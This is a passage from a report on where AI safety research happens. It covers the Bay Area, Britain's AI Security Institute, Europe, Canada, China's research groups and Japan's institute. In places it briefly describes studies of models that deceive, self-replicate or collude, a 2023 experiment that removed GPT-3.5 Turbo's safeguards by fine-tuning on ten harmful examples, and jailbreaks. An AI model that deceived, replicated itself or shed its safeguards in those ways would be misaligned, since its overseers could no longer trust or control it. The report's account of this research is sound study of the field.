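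Closeness to the companies can also make it harder for researchers to judge them independently. Constellation, a centre where independent researchers work, helps Anthropic and OpenAI train people by supporting their fellowships. Many independent researchers have friends and former colleagues at the labs, and a lab job is often the best-paid next step. None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding. Bank regulators commonly move resident examiners to another bank after some years so that they don't grow too close to the one they supervise. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce the same risk, but it would do little about friendships outside work if the evaluators all still lived in the same few neighbourhoods.

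A study of the life sciences shows how a close circle can keep newcomers out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died during their careers. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields. People who had never worked with the scientists, many of them new to the subfield, published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The study concerns leading scientists and their collaborators, not cities, so it doesn't show that a hub has the same effect. But it makes it plausible that a field led by a few people who know each other well will miss good work from outside, and a hub makes that kind of leadership more likely.

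Housing in the Bay Area is among the most expensive in the United States, so a fixed grant supports fewer researchers there than in most other places. Fellowships shift part of this cost to funders. Constellation's visiting fellowship covers housing, travel and meals but normally pays no stipend, although the organisation may arrange a paid residency for someone who needs one. Three to six months without pay is easier for people with savings and no dependants, and others cannot come at all because of visa restrictions.

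Ideas also tend to flow one way, out of Berkeley. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an event there that closed an eight-week fellowship for online content creators. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety organisation Palisade Research, said people were needed to explain what "folks here are figuring out" to the rest of the world. Public education is a reasonable aim, but it does not bring outsiders' objections back to the researchers.

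### How long people need to be there

Much of the benefit of a hub may come from short visits. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers at a Harvard Medical School event to rooms for 90 minutes to describe their work. Pairs who had shared a room were about 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had not, although few pairs in either group applied. The researchers all worked in the same city, which made it easy to follow up, but the result suggests that people often fail to collaborate because they don't know about each other, and that a visit can introduce them.

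The four free weeks at FAR.Labs would allow many such meetings, as would Constellation's visiting fellowship. *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation (due June 13)* describes the fellowship as a way for people outside the Bay Area to take part in Constellation's community. A funder who wants people to exchange ideas without concentrating so much of the field in the Bay Area could pay for more visits and for jobs elsewhere that visitors can return to.

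Moving to Berkeley may well improve a newcomer's chances of getting a job, which can make the move worth the rent. The field gains much less if the job would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate in Nairobi or Warsaw whom nobody in Berkeley had met. The success of people who moved is therefore weak evidence that concentrating the field in one place produces more or better research. Stronger evidence would come from employers who hired some candidates based on paid trial work, without knowing where they lived, and compared their performance with that of people hired through personal connections.

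## Assessing London, Oxford and Cambridge as a second centre

Southern England has the largest group of AI safety organisations outside the Bay Area. Six of the 25 biggest employers on McAleese's 2025 list have their main offices in London, Oxford or Cambridge. They employ 214 of the 651 staff (33%), compared with 37% in the Bay Area. If half of Google DeepMind's safety staff work in California, the British share falls to 30%.

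Britain ranks lower by published work, with only 4% of ETO's safety articles. London, Oxford and Cambridge are therefore a second centre of safety organisations, but not of safety research under ETO's broad definition.

### How the balance moved to London

Oxford was the first of the three cities to become important to AI safety research. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the university in 2005 and was its director when he published *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced many researchers to the risks of advanced AI. GovAI began inside the institute and became independent in 2021.

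The institute's difficulties came from the university rather than a lack of donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered the institute up to about £13 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, stopped it from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford still has academics who work on AI safety and small independent groups such as Forethought, which asks its researchers to work from Oxford or from Constellation's building in Berkeley.

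Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, founded in 2016. Both cover more than AI safety, and the first also studies pandemics and environmental collapse. Cambridge lost one of its main technical groups when David Krueger moved to Montreal in 2024.

London had DeepMind from 2010 but few other safety employers until 2023. That year the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, also started work, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office with roughly the same role as Constellation in Berkeley. Oxford lost its best-known safety organisation within about a year of these openings.

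London also has a large pool of potential recruits. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 6.7% of respondents lived in London and 5.7% in the Bay Area. About a third of the respondents living in Britain had come from another country, compared with an eighth of those living in the United States.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before their release, and researches ways to make them safer. It is part of the British government but has no power to regulate companies. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so most AI ethics research falls outside its remit.

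According to AISI's *About*, the institute has over 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, gives roughly 100 employees in total. That is probably too low, and McAleese's figure of 75 is probably out of date.

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify over how many years. Spread over four years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 45%.

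Many of AISI's senior staff came from labs and universities. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director and later chief scientist. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal came from Oxford. Younger staff include Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. Davies joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

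Keeping senior people has been harder. Irving, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), called the institute his favourite job so far but said he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons, to start a non-profit for alignment research. It will have a large office in Berkeley, and several members of AISI's alignment team are joining, some probably from London. Leung left her full-time post at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither cited pay, so there is little evidence here that government salaries drove them out, but their departures show how easily the institute's leaders can move to California.

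In 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, where it planned to hire more people, work with the American institute and meet other researchers (*Announcing our San Francisco office*). The London office then had just over 30 staff, and a research director was to lead a technical team in San Francisco, according to TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office*. AISI's *Careers* page now offers work in London and six other British cities but doesn't mention San Francisco, and the posts listed in *Current openings at AI Security Institute* in October 2026 were in London. If the San Francisco office still exists, it seems to play little part in recruitment.

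The institute also funds researchers it doesn't employ. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offers grants of up to £1 million. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, from a fund of about £27 million. The average would be about £450,000 if the whole fund went to those projects. The grants can support researchers who can't or don't want to take a job in Whitehall.

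### How a government employer changes who can work in the field

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. A Nigerian or Indian policy analyst can qualify by citizenship, while an American or Brazilian one usually needs some form of settled status in Britain. These rules probably make the technical teams more international than the policy teams.

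AISI's technical jobs are less open to people moving to the UK than they first appear, because some roles need security clearance. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, states a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed vetting, the highest level AISI lists, usually requires ten years.

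AISI asked applicants for an earlier vacancy, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, to commit to at least 24 months. Someone who moved to Britain for that job and stayed only 24 months would leave at about the time they became eligible for the basic check. A foreign student finishing a three-year British doctorate would usually be eligible already. The rules therefore favour people who studied in Britain, as well as those who grew up there.

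Clearance also affects what people can do once they have a job. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the interviewee Wallich says that experts without a long history of British residence may be unable to share their technical knowledge in classified settings. A newcomer to Britain could run an experiment on hacking and then be barred from the meeting where officials discuss its implications. Someone with clearance, who might know less about the work, would brief them instead.

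Pay limits mainly affect senior researchers. AISI's technical salaries run from £65,000 to £145,000, while the median full-time worker in Britain earned about £39,000 in 2025. A new graduate can therefore live well on the lowest rate, and few staff would need savings to get by. Senior researchers may be giving up far more, and The Star reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. People with savings can afford to refuse such offers more easily than people who support relatives.

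AISI pays more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base, worth about £21,600. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* records the same maximum salary in 2025, with a base of £68,770. The higher base has increased the pension contribution but not the total salary. Over the same period, competition from the labs was probably driving up pay for the people AISI most needed.

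Senior recruits may also have to give up investments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen enormously. Requiring such sales is sensible for a body that tests Anthropic's models, but it will deter some lab employees, who often hold much of their wealth in company shares.

### How independent it is of California

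The British centre's independence can be judged partly by who funds it. The table gives the main source of funding for each of the six employers, with McAleese's estimates of their full-time equivalents.

| Employer | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | British government |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Google |
| GovAI | 40 | Donors, including Coefficient Giving |
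| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity |
| Apollo Research | 19 | Donors, including Coefficient Giving, and work for AI companies |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity |

Google and Coefficient Giving both have their headquarters in the Bay Area. Employers that depend at least partly on one of them have 99 of the 214 staff (46%). The other 115 (54%) work for employers with mainly British funding, 75 of them at AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute works mostly on the social effects of AI, and perhaps a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's staff study very powerful systems. Outside government, therefore, British money pays for very little of the work on catastrophic risks at these large employers. University groups and smaller organisations would add some, but if a future government closed AISI, this second centre would lose most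 of its financial independence from the Bay Area.

Company money also supports some of AISI's own grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund. The project's other listed backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and public bodies from Canada and Australia. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) connected these contributions with questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The money lets AISI fund more researchers, but it also means that companies help pay for a programme run by the people who test their models.

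AISI also depends on the companies for access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and Anthropic could have refused to provide it. AISI published its findings six days after the model was announced. It has still found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but it shares much of its research only with companies and certain government agencies, so outsiders can't check how it handles the most awkward results.

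The three leading American labs all have a presence in London. Google has owned London-based DeepMind since 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in the city in 2023. A researcher at AISI can move to any of them without leaving London. This probably helps the city keep researchers, but it also means that many of them share employers, colleagues and career plans with people in San Francisco.

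MATS links the two places even more closely by running a single fellowship in Berkeley and London. In 2024, 36 of its fellows continued their projects for four months after the main programme. About 16 worked at LISA in London, four at FAR.Labs in Berkeley, and the other 16 remotely. Most fellows who used an office chose London, partly because visa rules made a longer stay easier there. Their mentors often worked in California, and the money for the extension generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism.

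London is more useful as a check on California if its researchers are free to pursue different ideas. Irving used to think that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. After two years at AISI, he concluded that the companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside organisations might find strategies that work. He had worked both inside and outside AI companies, but he was also about to found an outside organisation, so he had a stake in the answer. His judgement supports having independent research groups, but they need not be in Britain, and his own is going to Berkeley.

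### Other cities in Europe and Canada

No other European city has a comparable set of safety employers. Paris has the non-profit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and a government institute that France created in 2025 by coordinating existing agencies. Germany has 5% of ETO's safety articles, slightly more than Britain, but much of its best-known technical work is done in Tübingen, while policy groups are more prominent in Berlin. In Prague, Jan Kulveit, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University.

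Zurich is stronger in technical research because of its university, ETH, and the AI companies that recruit from it. It is probably also the most international of these cities. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 62% of respondents living in Switzerland had come from another country, nearly twice the British figure. However, the survey covers effective altruists rather than AI safety researchers specifically, and few respondents lived in Switzerland.

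Montreal has the best claim to be a third centre in this group. Mila, the research institute Yoshua Bengio founded there, led roughly as many papers in the conference count as Google DeepMind did. McAleese lists 15 people in Krueger's group. In 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems without goals of their own. It started with about $30 million from donors, several of them American.

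Toronto has the Vector Institute, several well-known safety researchers at the University of Toronto, and CIFAR, which runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Canada gave the safety institute C$50 million over five years, so its annual budget is less than a tenth of AISI's.

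## Finding the safety research done in China

By ETO's count, China publishes more AI safety articles than any country except the United States, but few of the authors work at organisations that English speakers would recognise as safety groups. This is largely why China's share of the field is under 2% in one count and 12% in another. Finding the missing researchers requires searching university departments, state laboratories and companies, partly in Chinese.

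### Why English-language lists miss most of it

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, publishes the most useful guide, a series of reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. The July 2026 edition identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). McAleese's technical list includes only one Chinese group, largely because counting by employer misses most university researchers.

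China has few independent safety organizations like METR or Apollo Research, partly because donors can't easily fund them. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but the figures don't show how much went to AI safety. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Researchers who need a salary therefore have good reason to stay at a university, a state laboratory or a company.

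Few of these groups grew out of effective altruism. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post from April 2023, found one organisation building the field in China and one group doing technical alignment research. A follow-up, *AI Safety in China*, guessed that 10 to 20 people had safety jobs there, most of them expatriates from effective altruism, and called effective altruism a toxic brand in the country. About a year later, Concordia identified 11 key research groups. Some of the difference is growth, but the forum post was based mainly on effective altruist, rationalist and safety forums, where most Chinese professors never post. Rationalist outreach to China was still new in October 2026, when *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) described several recent projects.

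Concordia, the main English-language source on Chinese safety research, is a partial exception. Its founder, Brian Tse, was already known in the Western field because he had been a policy affiliate of the Oxford group that became GovAI.

### What the Chinese word for safety covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) argues that this double meaning blurs the lines between severe AI risks, public safety and regime security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. It began with political security and warned that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to divide society.

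Official tests have a similarly wide scope. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the term as "safety/security", which is clumsy but avoids guessing which meaning is intended.

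Anyone searching for research on severe risks in Chinese should combine the general word with narrower ones.

| Chinese term | Usual translation | What a search is likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety or security | Everything from severe risks to cybersecurity and censorship |
| 内容安全 (*neirong anquan*) | Content security | Filtering of text and images, including political material |
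| 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Alignment | Ways to make models follow people's intentions or values |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | Loss of control | Systems that people cannot stop or correct |

English names vary as well. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also appears as the Beijing AI Safety Institute and the Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance, so someone compiling a list could mistakenly count it three times.

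### The main groups

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University works mainly on how to train models to behave well. Yang came to safety from reinforcement learning, which he studied at University College London. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues in the group trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The chatbot then learns to maximise the first score while keeping the second, on average, below a fixed limit. Developers can use the method against any content they label harmful. The group's BeaverTails dataset has 14 categories of harm, ranging from child abuse to controversial political topics.

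Tsinghua University has several safety research groups and more of ETO's most cited safety articles than any other institution (145, against 126 for Carnegie Mellon). Minlie Huang's group built SafetyBench, a test with 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, illegal activities and mental health. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, leads the university's College of AI, and Xue Lan leads an institute on the international governance of AI. Tsinghua researchers also work with companies. They worked with Ant Group, a financial technology firm, to design a security framework for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*).

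Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-wrote roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 count. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, promotes the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. Zhou also chairs a national standards group, through which the laboratory's ideas could enter official rules.

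Yi Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so a count could include him twice. The institute has released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw. Zeng often writes and speaks about ethics and existential risk, while much of the academy's large output in ETO's data falls under a broader definition of safety.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is more like a network than an employer. Leading institutions launched it at the French AI Action Summit in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and identifies it as a research network. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, who all have posts elsewhere, and adding its members to a national total would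 count many people twice.

Company research is harder to find. ETO credits Tencent with 162 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and Alibaba with 125. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results. ByteDance set up a safety department in 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, but a count of papers will include its staff only if the company lets them publish.

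### Concordia's counts

Concordia counts technical papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most capable general models, and identifies the key groups that wrote a large part of them. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. The 2026 edition reports 57 for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Monthly output has grown almost fourfold in about two years, and the number of key groups has risen from 11 to 28.

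The rise from 36 to 57 is less certain than the longer trend because it compares only two months. If papers appeared at random times, chance could change the difference of 21 by nearly 20 in either direction, and conference deadlines make monthly totals vary even more.

At April's pace, Concordia would count nearly 700 papers a year. ETO, which uses a broader definition, counted an average of about 1,100 articles a year from China from 2019 to 2024, when the field was much smaller. Most of the articles ETO counts probably fall outside Concordia's definition.

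Neither source gives staff numbers. If each of the 28 groups had five full-time safety researchers, China would have 19% of a corrected version of McAleese's technical list (140 of 734). With ten each, it would have 32%. Adding the groups that the list misses in other countries would lower both shares, but McAleese's count of 10 people in China is clearly far too low.

Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese researchers take severe risks seriously, because much of its work is bringing the two sides together. The Hong Kong-linked China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, calls Concordia well connected and warns readers not to let China's many promises and discussions "mesmerize" them. This is a reason to check how Concordia classifies borderline papers, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth, because the papers are public.

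### How the topics compare with Western work

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) resembles the risk reports of American labs. The lab's researchers tested recent Chinese and Western models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. For each danger, they considered where someone would deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require.

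They then placed the models in green, yellow or red zones. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a red line means developers should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. The findings are for models from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

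The thresholds follow the same logic as those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies. But the Shanghai report gives persuasion its own category, while about three months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had removed it from the main risks its framework tracks. Persuasion matters more to a government that worries about public opinion, though many Western researchers study it too.

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues in Yang's group at Peking University, tries to explain why later training can so easily undo a model's safety training. It won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main conference on language technology. Western researchers also study this problem. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, mostly at Princeton and Virginia Tech, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only ten harmful examples.

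Ji and colleagues treated training as a form of data compression. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, then from a much smaller set of alignment examples. Their theory predicts that further training disturbs what the model learned from the small set far more than what it learned from the large one. To test this, they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on the opposite. Models given more of the good training performed better at first but declined faster once the bad training began. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those first trained on more text.

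The experiments used fairly small models, and a tendency to return to earlier behaviour doesn't mean that a model has goals it is trying to protect. Still, the paper resembles safety research done in Berkeley or London, and its findings matter to anyone who releases a model's weights, since users can then train the model further.

Other Chinese papers from 2025 and 2026 cover interpretability, the safety of models that design proteins, and the risk that AI agents copy themselves. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, mentions the last of these topics. The newsletter chooses papers for readers interested in severe risks, so its selection probably makes Chinese research look more like Western research than it is.

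### Contact across the border

The best-known regular meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell began in October 2023. They bring together senior scientists to agree on public statements about severe risks. The first meeting was in Oxford, and later ones were in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

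The Beijing statement proposed red lines for AI, including limits on self-replication, deception and help with weapons. Several of these reappear in the Shanghai laboratory's tests a year later, which suggests the ideas spread beyond the people who signed. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning from the London participants that within a year people with little skill would have access to some cyberattack abilities that only states now have. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the dialogues with the meetings of scientists from East and West during the Cold War. The signatories are a small, eminent and self-selected group, so their agreement is poor evidence of what ordinary researchers in either country think.

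Researchers in China have also worked with colleagues abroad. Ji and Yang wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) with colleagues, including some from Concordia and American institutions. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and scientists from China and the United States helped write the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge started AIR Net, a research network on AI development and governance.

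The US government has placed export controls on some of the Chinese institutions most willing to talk about safety. In January 2025 it put the AI company Zhipu on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell Zhipu controlled technology. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments. In March 2025 the government added the Beijing Academy of AI, which had helped to host the Beijing dialogue. A listing doesn't ban joint papers, but it may make an American university's lawyers cautious. Controls on advanced chips probably harm companies more than university groups, which can run many safety experiments on small open models.

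Travel has become harder for some researchers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Professors and non-profit staff seem to have more freedom. Yao and Zhang attended the London dialogue, and in October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

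The OpenAI visit came during a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, which CyberScoop put at roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million interactions. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The visit shows that the dispute didn't end contact, but Concordia doesn't build models and faces no such accusation. Contact between companies has probably suffered more.

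The dispute could also make experiments harder, because a Chinese safety group that sends thousands of test questions to an American model may look much like a company copying it. The distrust is mutual. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote about not trusting Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI open and cheap (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

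Official talks have been rarer than meetings between scientists. The US and Chinese governments held one AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In the Chinese version, from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao blames politics more than technical disagreement and asks both sides not to add sanctions before they talk.

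### Concern about severe risk, or compliance with content rules

People disagree about why Chinese safety research has grown. Some think scientists and officials have become worried about severe risks, while others think companies and institutions are mostly responding to rules about what a chatbot may say.

Prominent scientists have voiced such worries for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects many similar statements that experts made in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences, which suggests that such warnings aren't aimed only at foreigners.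 Concordia also publishes risk ratings in which Chinese models generally do worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, apparently without trouble from the authorities.

Government documents have moved in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2025, contains more on catastrophic risks than the first. The 2026 version recognises loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology as risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely soon.

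The evidence for compliance is strongest for companies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes national standards that test whether a model's answers respect "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 had helped draft those standards. Lee argues that developers worry more about breaking rules on political content than about distant catastrophes, because a violation can threaten their business now. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoided answering when the group asked it to evaluate Xi Jinping or explain the events of 4 June 1989.

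Companies also publish very little about severe risks. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The developers published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests in private, and the total includes older and smaller models that posed little danger. Even so, if concern about catastrophe were driving company research, more of that research would probably be public by now.

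Compliance is a poor explanation for papers on self-replication or strategic deception, since a company can satisfy the content rules without studying either. It can explain papers on filtering harmful answers. Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, fits either compliance or concern about severe risk. Someone with Concordia's list of papers could sort them by topic and see which topics have grown fastest. For now, concern about severe risk seems the better explanation for much of the work at Shanghai AI Laboratory and in Yang's and Zeng's groups, and compliance seems the better explanation for most of the companies' work.

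## Comparing how Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India built safety research

The governments of Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India each announced an AI safety institute between February 2024 and January 2025, when few researchers in their countries studied severe risks from AI. In China, by contrast, several universities already had safety research groups before the country's leading institutions launched a counterpart to these institutes in 2025.

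| Institute | Announced or opened | Host | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government IT agency | 31, some part-time (April 2026) | ¥8.8 billion in the latest supplementary budget |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | No public 2026 figure found | S$50 million from 2022, for the centre that became the institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A government research laboratory | No public 2026 figure found; about 30 planned at launch | No public figure found, but a sharp rise planned for 2026 |
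| India | January 2025 | The government's IndiaAI Mission | No public figure found | No separate figure found |

Only Japan seems to have public 2026 figures for both staff and money. The older plans for South Korea, Singapore and India show what their governments intended, but they aren't much of a guide to how many people work there now.

### Japan

In December 2023, a month after Britain held the first AI safety summit, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, told officials to create an AI safety institute. It opened two months later inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research bodies take part, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. The institute can't fine companies or approve products, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains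 in *Post Election Japan*.

Japan's AI Safety Institute had 31 staff in April 2026, compared with more than 200 at its British counterpart, according to the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). Some of the 31 also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, so the number of full-time equivalents must be lower. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute attributes its small staff to a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. The British institute gets around the pay limits with a large technical allowance.

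Most of the institute's published work is practical guidance for companies, including guides to red-teaming, data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. Cabinet Office officials concluded that the institute had produced only guides because it lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. It was not checking models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) or for attempts to steer users' opinions.

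The Japan AI Safety Institute says it developed a testing tool that was released as open-source software in September 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office says the institute commissioned what is apparently the same tool from NEC and other companies, then published it under its own name. A count of Japanese safety researchers based on output should therefore include people at the contractors and at the National Institute of Informatics, which made some of the datasets that the AI Safety Institute shares abroad.

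Money is no longer the main constraint. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, and the government provided ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan). An earlier supplementary budget had included ¥380 million. The plan's timetable is slower, with 60 staff during the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. If 60 people spent the ¥8.8 billion in one year, each would spend about ¥147 million, more than twice what the British institute spends per head.

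Much of the money will therefore pay for work outside the institute, including a national laboratory's research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. The industry ministry, METI, plans to fund private companies through the institute to produce new guides and benchmarks (*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, 2026). The Cabinet Office has also asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Three would work on AI security and national security, and most of the rest would draft guidelines or handle administration. Such loans spread knowledge through the ministries, but the institute loses each official at about the time they have learned the subject. For its technical posts, the institute is trying to hire researchers directly. By July 2026 it had replaced its six teams with three, one of them for evaluation and research.

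Japan also has a small community that didn't come from the government. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a non-profit that hopes to connect Japanese researchers with each other and with groups abroad. In June 2024 one of its leaders, Takahashi (2024), set it the goal of making alignment a normal part of research and public discussion in Japan within 18 months. In January 2026 ALIGN broadened its interests by starting a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis", the idea that people and AI systems should flourish together and protect each other's well-being.

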